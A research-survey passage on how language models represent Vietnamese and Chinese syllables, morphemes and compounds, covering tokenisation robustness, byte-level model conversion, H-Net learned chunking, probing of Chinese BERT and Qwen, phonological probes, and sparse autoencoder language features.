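Yang and colleagues used two interventions to test whether the model needs the recovered tokens. In the first, they took the direction w that stands for a missing token in the model's output table and removed it from the hidden states h at that token's letters:

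h ← h − (h·w)w

Removing these directions from an early layer onwards greatly reduced accuracy, while starting in a late layer had little effect. But starting early also changes more layers, and the paper reports no comparison with removing unrelated directions. Qwen's output table also differs from the table of starting vectors used to define recovery.

The second intervention blocked attention between letters of the same token. Blocking it in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models. In one example, a question about the capital of France, blocking attention only among the letters of "France" reduced the probability of "Paris" from 0.9998 to 0.18, with Rome, Berlin and Madrid next. The model still predicted mainly capital cities, which suggests that the blocking disrupted information about the country but not about the kind of answer required.

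These tests show the layers rebuilding only the tokeniser's own units, because T contains nothing else. Most English tokens are words, so the results can't show whether a model is restoring its tokens or finding words. For ordinary Vietnamese text, T could contain "học" and "sinh" but never "học sinh" (student), so a model could score 100% without joining any syllables. The spaces, which stay in the text as separate characters in the paper's example, would help it find syllables but not longer words.

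### Unusual tokens in Vietnamese and Chinese

No one appears to have measured recovery scores in Vietnamese, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports accuracy in 27 languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Chinese, when each text is cut at random into valid tokens that the tokeniser would not normally choose. On average across languages and tests, scores fell by 9.9% of their usual value for Gemma 3 12B, 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 23.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Splitting the text into characters lowered the scores of all three models by more.

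Some of the loss could come from the greater number of tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tested unusual splits with at most 5% more tokens than normal. With these splits, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on science questions fell from 81.8% to 79.4% in Vietnamese, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English and from 86.9% to 86.7% in Chinese. An unusual split of Vietnamese mostly breaks a syllable or detaches the space before it. The model therefore seems to rely somewhat more on its usual Vietnamese syllable tokens than on its usual English tokens, though the difference is only about two points on one test.

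Chinese models also perform fairly well under larger changes to their tokens. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues split Chinese text into characters, and Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.6 points on a test of general knowledge and 2.0 on arithmetic problems. This is a milder change than splitting English into letters, because many Chinese tokens are already single characters.

### Converting a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes

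A model that reads letters for one test still has its old vocabulary. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) permanently deleted every merged token from the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Of the original 248,320 entries, only the 256 possible bytes and some special markers remained. They then continued training the whole model.

In an earlier conversion, *Bolmo* (2025), Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues trained a component to end each group of bytes where the old tokeniser would have ended a token, so the main layers still received one vector per token. The 27-billion-parameter model has no such component and processes the five bytes of "học" as five separate positions in all 64 layers.

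Training had two stages, both using only Chinese and English text. The first used dictionary entries for Chinese characters and words, along with general dialogue, to teach the model how bytes form characters. The second added large amounts of Wikipedia text.

In English, prediction error, measured in bits per byte, fell from 4.43 to 0.58, about the original model's level, within 100 training steps. In Chinese, it started at 3.02, was still 2.02 after 100 steps, and reached the original model's level of about 0.78 only during the second stage. The original model had almost never received Chinese characters as bytes, since 99.4% of them came in larger tokens. The bytes also offer few clues. The character 学 (study) consists of the bytes E5, AD and A6, and thousands of other characters begin with E5.

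After the first stage, Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 12 technical terms, such as "gradient descent" and "deadlock", asking about each in five ways:

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Translate the English term into Chinese | 0 of 12 |
| Translate the Chinese term into English | 6 of 12 |
| Asked and answered in Chinese | 6 of 12 |
| Asked in English, answered in Chinese | 11 of 12 |
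| Asked in Chinese, with the English term in brackets | 12 of 12 |

The model could answer questions about these terms in Chinese if it saw the English name, so it still had the concepts and could write Chinese, but it had lost the connection between each concept and its Chinese written form. By 3,000 steps into the second stage, it translated all 12 terms into Chinese correctly. The test is tiny, and Zhang and colleagues used it only to guide training, but the difference between 0 and 12 correct translations is too large to attribute to chance.

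These results suggest that the model's concepts did not depend on its Chinese tokens, although it had learned to reach them through those tokens. Its knowledge of some facts about characters seems to have depended on the tokens more. Even after both stages, the new model correctly chose a character with the same sound only 57.5% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the original model, and counted strokes correctly 47% of the time, compared with 63%. Its score on an exam of general knowledge in Chinese fell less, from 88.1% to 83.4%. The new model did better on some tasks because it could manipulate characters more accurately. On one test of swapping characters, its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 91.5%.

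The converted model handled Vietnamese surprisingly well, given that neither training stage included any. In a small test of 22 languages, it had to copy a sentence, translate one from Chinese and answer a question about a capital city. When it answered directly, it produced usable text in 11 languages, including Vietnamese. In others, such as Thai, its output broke down into loops or nonsense. When it reasoned at length before answering, it failed in Vietnamese too, because its reasoning looped.

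The layers may have been able to assemble Vietnamese syllables from bytes using what they had learned from English letters. But the automatic check tested only for repetition and the right script, so for Vietnamese it would have accepted any non-repetitive text in Latin letters, including English. Zhang and colleagues also did not examine hidden states, so it is unknown whether the converted model rebuilds its old tokens or forms Chinese and Vietnamese words in some other way.

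### Models that learn where to cut

Converted models may keep habits from their old tokenisers. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) describes H-Net, which was trained from scratch on bytes and never had a tokeniser. A small network first processes every byte. A router then selects some positions, and only the vectors at those positions go on to the main network, which has most of the parameters. Another small network uses the results to predict each next byte.

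The router computes a query q and a key k from the vector at each byte, using matrices that it learns in training. It compares each query with the key one position earlier:

pₜ = ½ [1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)]

A new chunk begins wherever pₜ is at least 0.5, that is, wherever the cosine is zero or negative. Suppose the earlier key is (1, 0). If the current query is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and pₜ is 0.1, so the chunk continues. If the query is (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is −0.6 and pₜ is 0.8, so a new chunk begins. During training, the model learns queries and keys that start new chunks where they most help it predict the text.

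H-Net's chunk sizes are only partly learned. Its training objective includes a penalty for straying from a target length, because otherwise the model might keep every byte or almost none. The target was six bytes for the version with one stage of chunking.

In English, this version made most of its cuts at spaces. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that words are natural units of text. Their test with the spaces removed supports this view, because H-Net still often cut between words and so was not simply reacting to the space character. But the target length may also have encouraged cuts at spaces, since cutting English at every space gives chunks of 6.0 bytes on average, the same as the target. A much shorter or longer target might have led to different units.

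A second version repeats the process to group the first chunks into larger ones. Its first stage cut at spaces and after the first few letters of a word. Its second stage produced words and some longer groups, including "such as" and "the backbone". The learned units do not follow morphemes closely. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) reports morpheme-alignment scores below 0.1 for H-Net in every language tested. One reason may be that H-Net cuts mostly between words and seldom inside them.

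Chinese is a harder test because it is written without spaces. Hwang and colleagues trained three models on the same Chinese text with about the same amount of computation. The models were a standard transformer with the Llama 3 tokeniser, an H-Net with a fixed rule for cutting at spaces and similar bytes, and a two-stage H-Net that learned where to cut. The last column gives accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to.

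| Model | Bytes per unit | Layers in main network | Bits per byte | Pronoun test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with tokeniser | 3.62 | 15 | 0.740 | 59.9% |
| H-Net, fixed rule | 3.38 | 19 | 0.748 | 62.9% |
| H-Net, learned cuts | 5.81 | 30 | 0.703 | 66.3% |

Learned cuts gave the best results on both measures. The average chunk was just under two characters long, about the length of 学生 (student), but this does not show that the chunks are words. Longer chunks leave fewer positions to process, so this model could have twice as many main layers as the transformer with the same amount of computation. The extra layers may explain much of its advantage. *The Right Byte First* (2026) recommends assessing compression, boundary prediction and linguistic quality separately, and these Chinese results cover only compression and the model's performance.

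### How stable are the learned boundaries?

Two follow-ups from 2026 found that small changes in training can change where H-Net divides text. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) raised the target length gradually instead of fixing it at six. In their example sentence, the model with the fixed target split "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and "model" into three pieces, while the model with the rising target kept both words whole. The models were trained on the same English text, so the language alone did not determine the units. Their average accuracy on seven tests differed by only 0.6 points.

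Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, measured whether cuts fall where the next byte is hard to predict. Their score is the average surprisal of the next byte at the cuts divided by the average at all positions, where surprisal is −log p for a byte the model gave probability p. In text that was mostly English, German, code and mathematics, H-Net scored 1.19, little better than the 1.00 for cutting after every fifth byte. A model can follow word boundaries and still score low. Cutting at a word's first letter, for example, would score lower than cutting at the space before it, because the second letter of a word is usually easier to guess than the first.

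SOMBRERO, a modified version by Neitemeier and colleagues, adds a training objective that favours cuts before unpredictable bytes. It scored 3.04 and also predicted text better than the original. When they enlarged both models to about 2.2 billion parameters, SOMBRERO still scored higher, at 3.1 against 2.0, but the two predicted text equally well, so larger models apparently don't need one particular set of boundaries.

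### Would H-Net stop at the Vietnamese syllable?

No published study appears to examine H-Net's boundaries in Vietnamese. If H-Net mainly learned to cut at spaces, its first units would be syllables. Its second stage could then join "học" and "sinh", as the English version joined "such" and "as", but it might equally join "là" and "một" ("is a").

If H-Net produced chunks with the average length of a Vietnamese syllable or word, this could reflect its target lengths and not the structure of Vietnamese. "Hà Nội là thủ đô của Việt Nam", the earlier sentence about Hanoi, takes 41 bytes with composed letters, or about 5.1 bytes per syllable and 8.2 per word, counting spaces. The one-stage target of six bytes is therefore close to the length of a syllable, and the two-stage target of nine is close to that of a word. Researchers would need to compare the individual cuts with a segmented corpus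 and repeat the training with other targets.

SOMBRERO favours cutting at unpredictable bytes, which might keep compounds together. In "thủ đô" (capital), "đô" is easy to predict after "thủ", so the space between them is a less useful place to cut than the space after the whole word. But the same would hold for frequent phrases that are not words.

H-Net's router also places each cut without access to the text that follows, and it cannot add a cut later. In "học sinh học sinh học" (students study biology), it could therefore miss the cut before "sinh học" (biology), and the main network would then have to correct the grouping.

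## Chinese, where one character is usually one syllable and one morpheme

Chinese, like Vietnamese and unlike English, forms words mostly by combining one-syllable morphemes. Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, cite estimates that compounds make up about 70% of existing Mandarin words and 95% of new ones. Chinese also has some words like the Vietnamese "xà phòng" (soap), such as 尴尬 (awkward), whose first character has no meaning of its own. Researchers have examined the hidden states of Chinese models more often than those of Vietnamese ones, so Chinese offers the closest available evidence on how models handle compounds of one-syllable morphemes.

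Chinese script lacks the spaces that keep Vietnamese syllables in separate tokens. It also distinguishes many morphemes that sound alike, while Vietnamese spelling does not. Vietnamese "đường", for example, means both "road" and "sugar", which Chinese writes as 路 and 糖. A Chinese character therefore usually carries more information about meaning than a Vietnamese syllable.

### Bytes, characters and words as tokens

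The vocabulary of Qwen3.8, the model that Zhang and colleagues converted to bytes, contains Chinese tokens of very different sizes. The smallest are single bytes, such as E5, the first byte of 学 (study). Common characters such as 学 have their own tokens, and very common words such as 学生 (student) almost certainly do too. On Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the tokens are single characters, and the average token has 3.84 bytes. A character normally takes three bytes, so the other 36% of tokens must average about 5.3 bytes, a little under two characters. Many of them are probably two-character words, though Zhang and colleagues note that the tokeniser often splits words.

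Some designers limit the length of Chinese tokens. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model whose Chinese tokens can have at most five characters. The program that built its vocabulary has a default limit of 16 characters, and counts a Chinese character the same as a Latin letter.

A tokeniser can keep a Chinese compound as one token or split it, depending mainly on how common the compound is. Researchers could therefore repeat Busigin and Pinter's comparison of whole and split words in Chinese, which they could not do with most Vietnamese tokenisers. But the mixture also makes Chinese results harder to interpret, because a model that receives 学生 as one token does not have to combine the two characters. Models that always receive single characters avoid this problem.

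### Word boundaries in Chinese BERT

Google's Chinese version of BERT takes one character per token. It is a small encoder by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?*, Wang, Cui and Zhang (2020) tested whether the model represents words, although its input does not mark them.

They first measured attention in two corpora with marked word boundaries. One of them, Chinese Treebank 9 (CTB9), averaged 26.3 characters per sentence, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each character about 3.8%. The table shows the highest average weight that any head gave to certain characters in CTB9.

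| Attention from | Attention to | Weight | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First character of a word | Last character of the same word | 64.7% | 3 |
| Last character of a word | First character of the same word | 59.7% | 3 |
| First character of a word | First character of the next word | 33.3% | 7 |
| Last character of a word | Last character of the previous word | 26.8% | 8 |
| Any character | Previous character | 91.9% | 7 |

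Position alone could explain some of these figures, because the last character of a two-character word comes right after the first, and a head that always attends to the next character would seem to follow words. But no head in layer 3 gave the next character more than 31.5% of its attention on average, so the head with 64.7% must respond to which characters are involved. That head does not always follow words. In a phrase about using foreign investment, the first character of 利用 (use) attended most to the first character of the following word, 外资 (foreign investment).

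Wang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each layer to recover the four word-position labels that HuTieuBERT receives as input. The table gives F1 scores for word segmentation on three of the five corpora they used, with the scores of programs built for the task in the last row.

| Layer | CTB9 | PKU | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.70 | 75.70 | 79.01 |
| 2 | 88.91 | 85.21 | 86.31 |
| 3 | 91.54 | 88.43 | 88.66 |
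| 4 | 92.20 | 88.74 | 89.37 |
| 7 | 92.01 | 88.68 | 89.69 |
| 12 | 89.68 | 85.80 | 87.40 |
| Segmentation program | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.4 |

Scores were highest in the middle layers, but most of the rise came by layer 3. HuTieuBERT and its Chinese version add their attention bias at about this depth.

Wang and colleagues did not report a probe on the starting vectors, which would have shown how well a probe can do by memorising individual characters. Such a probe would have to give 生 almost the same label everywhere, although it ends 学生 (student) and begins 生病 (to fall ill). The gain of 11.5 points between layers 1 and 4 on CTB9 therefore probably comes from information about neighbouring characters. The gain shows that the model can locate word boundaries, but not that it represents each word as a unit.

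Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on eight tasks and repeated the probe to see how different tasks draw on word information. The best layer's score, averaged over the five corpora, rose by 1.94 points after training on parts of speech, 1.77 after chunking (dividing sentences into short phrases) and only 0.27 after training on names. Three other tasks changed it by about 0.1 points or less, while news classification lowered it by 0.25 and natural language inference by 1.28.

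Part-of-speech labels belong to whole words, so training on them teaches the model where words are. The training data for this task came from an earlier release of the treebank behind CTB9, which could have raised the CTB9 score, but the gain was just as large on PKU, a separate corpus. The drop after inference training suggests that the inference task does not reward keeping word boundaries easy to read, but it doesn't prove that the model solved the task without words. The pattern was similar in the Vietnamese comparison of PhoBERT-v2 and BamiBERT, where the model trained on raw text did better on inference.

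This study's main result should carry over to a Vietnamese encoder such as BamiBERT, which receives common syllables as whole tokens, much as Chinese BERT receives characters. Word boundaries would probably become readable in early layers too, though perhaps slightly later because ambiguous syllables such as "đường" require more context. The result applies less directly to generative models, which process 学 without access to the next character.

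### Identifying a word from its last token

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 newer models, most of them generative, across six languages, using sentences from Universal Dependencies. At each layer, they took the hidden state at a word's last token and trained one probe to predict the word's lexeme, or dictionary form, and another to predict its inflection. English "walk" and "walked" have the same lexeme but different inflections.

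The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for the lexeme. Goldfish is a small model trained only on Chinese.

| Model and language | Input | 25% depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.844 | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Goldfish, Chinese | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.887 | 0.824 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Russian | 0.315 | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.696 |

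If a word has several tokens, the starting vector of the last token usually isn't enough to identify the word. For example, 学生 (student) and 医生 (doctor) both end in 生. Accuracy at the input therefore depends partly on how many words are single tokens. Qwen's accuracy on Chinese had risen to 0.983 by about the seventh of its 28 layers, probably because attention had brought information from earlier tokens to the last one.

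The other rows fit this explanation. Russian words have many different endings, so few are likely to be single tokens, and accuracy starts at only 0.315 before rising to 0.960. Goldfish starts much higher than Qwen on Chinese, perhaps because a vocabulary built only for Chinese has room for more whole words. Accuracy later declines in all four rows. Li and Subramani suggest that hidden states come to represent less of the current word's identity and more of its context.

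The peak of 0.983 does not show that Qwen joins characters into words. A linear probe could identify 学生 from a hidden state that contained 学 and 生 separately, by adding up the evidence for each. The test sentences may also contain words from the probe's training data.

Li and Subramani checked for memorisation by giving each word form a random label and training the same kind of probe on these labels. In Chinese, the probe was almost exactly as accurate with random labels as with real ones at every depth. This result was almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence of memorisation. The Chinese data have 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 word forms, so nearly every lexeme has only one form, and the random labels do little more than rename the categories. The check is more informative in Russian, where 20,943 lexemes have 59,830 forms and the probe's accuracy was up to 0.22 higher with real labels. Vietnamese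 words, like Chinese ones, don't change their form, so the check would not be informative there.

The other probe also measured something different in Chinese, which has almost no inflection. The Chinese test set contained 3,947 words labelled "singular" (in English, a singular noun), 2,074 labelled "base" (an uninflected verb), 300 labelled "positive" (an adjective that is neither comparative nor superlative) and only three labelled "plural" (a plural noun), so the probe was in effect distinguishing nouns, verbs and adjectives. For Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy was 0.893 at the input and between 0.950 and 0.957 at the later depths. Unlike the lexeme probe, from a quarter of the way up the model it did much better than with random labels.

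A Vietnamese version of the lexeme test would probably start well below 0.883, since compounds such as "học sinh" (student) and "vệ sinh" (hygiene) are always split and can end in the same token. If accuracy then rose as steeply as it did in Russian, that would be good evidence that information about the first syllable reaches the last one, but it would not settle whether the model combines the two into one unit.

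### Initials, finals and tones

A model might also represent units smaller than the morpheme. A Mandarin syllable has a final, a tone and usually an initial consonant. For example, 摆 (to put) is pronounced "bǎi", which has the initial "b", the final "ai" and the third tone. Chinese characters do not spell these parts out, and a model that receives 摆 as one token gets no separate token for any of them.

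Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, looked for this information in 2,300 common characters that have only one pronunciation. They presented each character by itself and after three prompts, one asking for its pronunciation, one asking for its meaning and one neutral. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the character and tested them on characters the probes had not been trained on, so the probes could not succeed by memorising each character's pronunciation.

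The table shows results for the basic version of Qwen2.5 7B, including two further experiments.

| Measure | Initial | Final | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories for the probe | 22 | 31 | 4 |
| Probe's best macro F1 in any layer | 0.736 | 0.667 | 0.695 |
| Accuracy at picking the homophone when the wrong answer differs only in this part | 67.7% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| Average effect of steering | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

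The tone probe already did fairly well on the starting vector and improved only modestly in later layers. The probes for initials and finals did much worse at first but improved sharply with depth. The pronunciation prompt also helped them more than it helped the tone probe. The prompt can't affect the starting vector, so any benefit must come from how the layers process the character in context.

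In the homophone test, the model had to prefer a true statement that two characters sound the same over a false one. For 摆 (bǎi), the true statement might name 百 (bǎi) and the false one 白 (bái). Guessing gives 50%, so the model did little better than chance when only the tone differed, although a probe could recover tone quite well. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 72.7% on these pairs and over 90% on every other kind. Ji and colleagues point out that comparing the tones of two characters may be harder than recognising the tone of one.

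The steering experiment tested whether changing the hidden state would change the model's answer. For a change of initial from "j" to "l", Ji and colleagues averaged the differences between pairs of characters such as one pronounced "jí" and one pronounced "lí". They added the resulting vector v to the hidden state h of a character with the initial "j":

h ← h + αv

The prompt asked for another character with the same initial. They measured the probability of answers beginning with "l" minus the probability of answers beginning with "j", at the most effective strength α. The effect extended to target characters that had not been used to build the vector v. For six changes of initial, 76% to 85% of these characters became more likely.

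Tone was much harder to steer, which fits the poor tone judgements, but both results may have the same cause. If the model can't reliably follow an instruction to name a character with the same tone, changing its representation of tone will have little effect on the answer.

Qwen2.5 7B evidently represents some information about sound below the level of the morpheme, but it could have learned initials and finals as properties of each character token rather than building characters from them. The byte conversion by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since letting the converted model reason at length did not restore its lost knowledge of pronunciation.

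These results depend heavily on Chinese script. Vietnamese spelling shows a syllable's initial, rhyme and tone, so a model that receives letters or bytes gets much of this information directly. A model with a single token for "học" does not, and the same kind of probe could test whether that token's vector contains the tone. But since Vietnamese marks most tones in writing, a successful probe might detect what the model has learned about spelling.

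### Tokens that cross syllable boundaries

English provides a way to test what happens when tokens and syllables disagree. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, measured the disagreement as

STAD = (1/n) Σᵢ |bᵢ − cᵢ|

where n is the number of gaps between letters in a word. At gap i, bᵢ is 1 if a token ends there and cᵢ is 1 if a syllable ends there; otherwise they are 0. "Musical" has six gaps and the syllables "mu", "si" and "cal". A tokeniser that cuts it into "mus" and "ical" makes one wrong cut and misses two boundaries, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

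They compared words that scored 0 with words that scored above 0.25. In Llama 3.1 8B, at 40% of the model's depth, a probe for the number of syllables explained 93.9% of the variation among aligned words and 78.9% among misaligned ones. For a probe that predicted the sequence of sounds, the figures were 32.1% and 28.5%.

The large difference in syllable counting is partly built into the comparison. If every token boundary matches a syllable boundary, a word has as many tokens as syllables, so the probe only has to recover the number of tokens. The smaller difference in predicting sounds is better evidence that alignment helps. Liao and Shi also found that misaligned words are more likely to have related words in other languages, so the two groups differ in more than their tokenisation.

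Another of their tests kept the words the same but put slashes between the letters, which forced the tokeniser to separate them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best accuracy of probes trained to detect rhymes rose from 79.8% to 85.1%. Whole-word tokens therefore seem to make some information about sound harder to read.

For Vietnamese, the score would mainly detect broken syllables. A tokeniser that cuts "viên" into "vi" and "ên" makes a wrong cut at one of the three gaps between letters, so it scores 1/3, while one with whole-syllable tokens always scores 0. Any disadvantage from misalignment should therefore be greater for models such as LFM2, which splits Vietnamese syllables, than for Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

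### Why 学生 is not just 学 plus 生

The meaning of a Chinese compound can be hard to predict from its characters. 书 means "book", so 书店 (bookshop) and 书架 (bookshelf) are easy to guess. But 草书, literally "grass book", is a cursive style of handwriting, and 秘书, literally "secret book", is a secretary. Vietnamese borrowed 秘书 as "bí thư", the title of a party secretary. 生 means "raw" in 生鱼片 (sashimi) and "become" in 生病 (to fall ill), and refers to a person in 学生 (student).

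Shen and Baayen tried to predict the vector of a compound from the vectors of its parts. Their vectors came from a published set that gives each word or character one fixed vector based on the contexts in which it occurs. For 学生, their formula is

ŝ(学生) = ½ [s(学) + d(学, first) + s(生) + d(生, second)]

Here s is a character's own vector, and d is the average change associated with the character in a given position. For example, d(生, second) is the average difference between the vector of a compound ending in 生 and the vector of that compound's first character. In the data, 50 compounds begin with 学 and 122 end with 生.

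Suppose s(学) is (1, 0), s(生) is (0, 1), d(学, first) is (1, 1) and d(生, second) is (2, 1). The predicted vector is then (2, 1.5), whereas plain addition gives (1, 1). Unlike plain addition, the formula accounts for character order, because d(生, first) can differ from d(生, second).

A prediction counted as correct if the compound's real vector was the closest one to it. The formula was right about 17% of the time for two-character compounds left out of the averages. Another method, which multiplies the characters' vectors by matrices learned from all the compounds, was right 14% of the time. The formula was right 38% of the time for compounds included in the averages, but each of these had contributed to its own prediction. If neither character occurs in any other compound, the formula reproduces the compound's real vector exactly.

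The characters can carry some information about the compound even though the figure is only 17%, because the test has thousands of possible answers and counts near-synonyms as wrong. Fixed vectors also mix all the senses of a character such as 生, while a language model's hidden states can separate them by context. But even with a correction for each character's usual contribution, the parts seldom identify the exact word. A model that represents 秘书 or "bí thư" correctly must therefore have learned something about that particular combination, whether it stores a vector for the compound or computes one when the parts appear together.

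This finding should apply to Vietnamese more readily than anything about Chinese tokens or pronunciation, since it concerns how compounds acquire meanings, not how people write them. Human readers also show similar patterns in the two languages. Shen and Baayen analysed how quickly people recognised 8,752 two-character Chinese words and found that whole-word frequency was by far the best predictor. The number of compounds sharing the second character had a much smaller effect. Pham found a similar pattern when Vietnamese readers decided whether two-syllable strings were words.

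## Sparse autoencoder features in Vietnamese text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's internal vectors without using labels. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts on which it is active. A probe, by contrast, can only find what its labels describe, and the researchers who trained probes on Chinese characters decided beforehand to look for word boundaries, dictionary forms or tones. If a model represents the morpheme "học" (study) or the word "học sinh" (student) as a unit, an SAE might produce a feature for it without anyone having looked for one.

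Two studies from 2025 found SAE features that respond mainly to Vietnamese. These features respond to the language in general, and the methods used to find them would have missed a feature for a single morpheme or word. SAEs also tend to produce features for individual tokens. Because a Vietnamese token is often also a morpheme, it is especially hard to tell which of the two a feature represents.

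### How an SAE works

An SAE rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. The main version in the work of Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, does this in two steps:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line computes a score for every feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, while TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second line multiplies the direction of each active feature by its score and adds up the results. Training adjusts the two matrices and the bias vectors b to bring x̂ as close as possible to x.

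Suppose vectors have only two components, k is 1 and the biases are zero. The SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with x. At the end of "học sinh", x is (3, 4). The scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so only the third feature stays active, and the SAE rebuilds the vector exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Where "sinh" is a separate verb meaning "give birth", x is (0, 4). The scores are 0, 4 and 3.2, so only the second feature stays active. After many such cases, a researcher would label the second feature "sinh" and the third "học sinh".

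Researchers normally train an SAE on the vector from one token position at a time, so it receives "học" and "sinh" as two unrelated examples. It can form a feature for "học sinh" only if the model has already moved information about "học" into the vector at "sinh". In a generative model, such a feature could be active only from the last token of the word onwards. The last token is also where researchers have decoded English words that span several tokens.

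### Features that mark Vietnamese

Andrylie and colleagues mainly studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They used SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had trained on the output of each layer's MLP. Each SAE has 131,072 features, at most 32 of which can be active at once. The researchers ran texts in 15 languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Chinese, through the model and recorded the share of each language's tokens on which each feature was active.

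To count as Vietnamese, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of Vietnamese tokens and in at least 98% of Vietnamese examples. The share of tokens it was active on in every other language also had to be less than half the Vietnamese share. A feature active on 40% of Vietnamese tokens and 15% of Thai tokens could qualify, but if it were active on 25% of Thai tokens, it would count as shared between the two languages.

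Of about two million features, 540 belonged to a single language, and 37 of these were Vietnamese. Two-thirds of the Vietnamese features were in the last four layers. Andrylie and colleagues applied the logit lens to each feature's direction to find which next tokens the feature makes more likely. The table gives some of the top tokens for five features, with layers counted from zero.

| Layer | Feature | Tokens it promotes |
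|---|---|---|
| 11 | 58535 | anh, ph, nh, tinh, Nguyen, Thanh, Viet, sinh |
| 14 | 54719 | ẩu, ôn, àm, ần, ăm, ộn, ướng, ấp |
| 14 | 71834 | Gi, Hi, Th, Tr, T, Bi, Hy, B |
| 15 | 56098 | tầm, lợi, biện, chứng, thần, xấu, chỗ, thảo |
| 15 | 92076 | Quảng, Hồ, Ninh, Đài, Nguyễn, Khu |

The layer 11 feature mixes fragments such as "ph" and "nh" with whole syllables such as "sinh". Its tokens are all frequent in Vietnamese but do not share a meaning. Feature 92076 favours capitalised syllables that occur in names, such as the surname "Nguyễn" and "Quảng", which begins the names of several provinces. Feature 56098 promotes complete syllables with unrelated meanings, including "xấu" (bad) and "chỗ" (place).

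The two features from layer 14 seem to reflect how the tokeniser splits syllables, and neither corresponds to a morpheme. One promotes the beginnings of capitalised syllables and the other promotes endings. When a syllable takes two tokens, the model has to produce the beginning and then the ending, so these features may help with successive steps of spelling.

These five features are among the clearest examples. Many others promote few recognisable pieces of Vietnamese. One in layer 13, for instance, promotes "locator", "weld" and "Presenter".

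### Switching the features off

To test whether the model uses these features, Andrylie and colleagues changed the MLP output x at every token:

x_new = x + αz_max d

Here d is the direction of a feature and z_max is its highest score in any of the texts. A negative α suppresses the feature. The study applied this to all the features of one language at once and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

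Suppressing the Vietnamese features of Llama 3.2 1B with α at −0.1 raised its perplexity on Vietnamese by 9.0, from 44.9, and on the other 14 languages by 0.7 to 5.8. In Gemma 2 2B, the same setting raised perplexity by roughly a thousand on Vietnamese and by 2.3 to 19.8 on the other languages. The features therefore matter mainly for Vietnamese. But the formula subtracts the same amount at every token, even where a feature was inactive, so some of the increase may come from pushing vectors to values that the model does not normally produce.

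Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different method on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAEs worked on hidden states instead of MLP outputs. For each of ten languages, again including Vietnamese, Thai and Chinese, they ranked features by

ν = average score in that language − average score in the other nine

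They then removed the directions of the two highest-ranked features from the hidden state at a given layer. This increased prediction error much more in the target language than in the others, though the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. In some layers, removing two French features together increased prediction error in French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately.

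Deng and colleagues also found that language features depend partly on the language of the preceding text, as well as on the current token. They tested sentences that end with a noun in another language, such as an English sentence about a museum that ends with "phòng trưng bày" (gallery). In their main example, from Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was weak on French and Korean nouns by themselves but stronger when the same nouns followed Spanish text. The French and Korean features were weaker on those nouns after Spanish text. Both effects were larger in deeper layers.

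Both selection methods would miss a feature for one morpheme. "Học" is a common syllable, but it makes up far less than 10% of ordinary Vietnamese text, and most sentences do not contain it. In the ranking by ν, if one token in 200 were "học", a feature that scored 20 on every "học" and zero elsewhere would average only 0.1 and rank far below a feature that scored 5 on every Vietnamese token. Neither study reported a morpheme feature, but because of these selection methods, that is no evidence that the models lack one.

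### What the automatic descriptions are worth

One part of the study by Andrylie and colleagues appears to show directly which units the model uses. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to describe each feature from 40 texts on which that feature was most active. In Vietnamese, the descriptions for layers 0, 3 and 4 mention morphemes, syllables and function words. Those for layers 7, 10 and 12 mention compound nouns, and those for layers 13 to 15 mention phrases and collocations. Andrylie and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which the model builds larger units from smaller ones.

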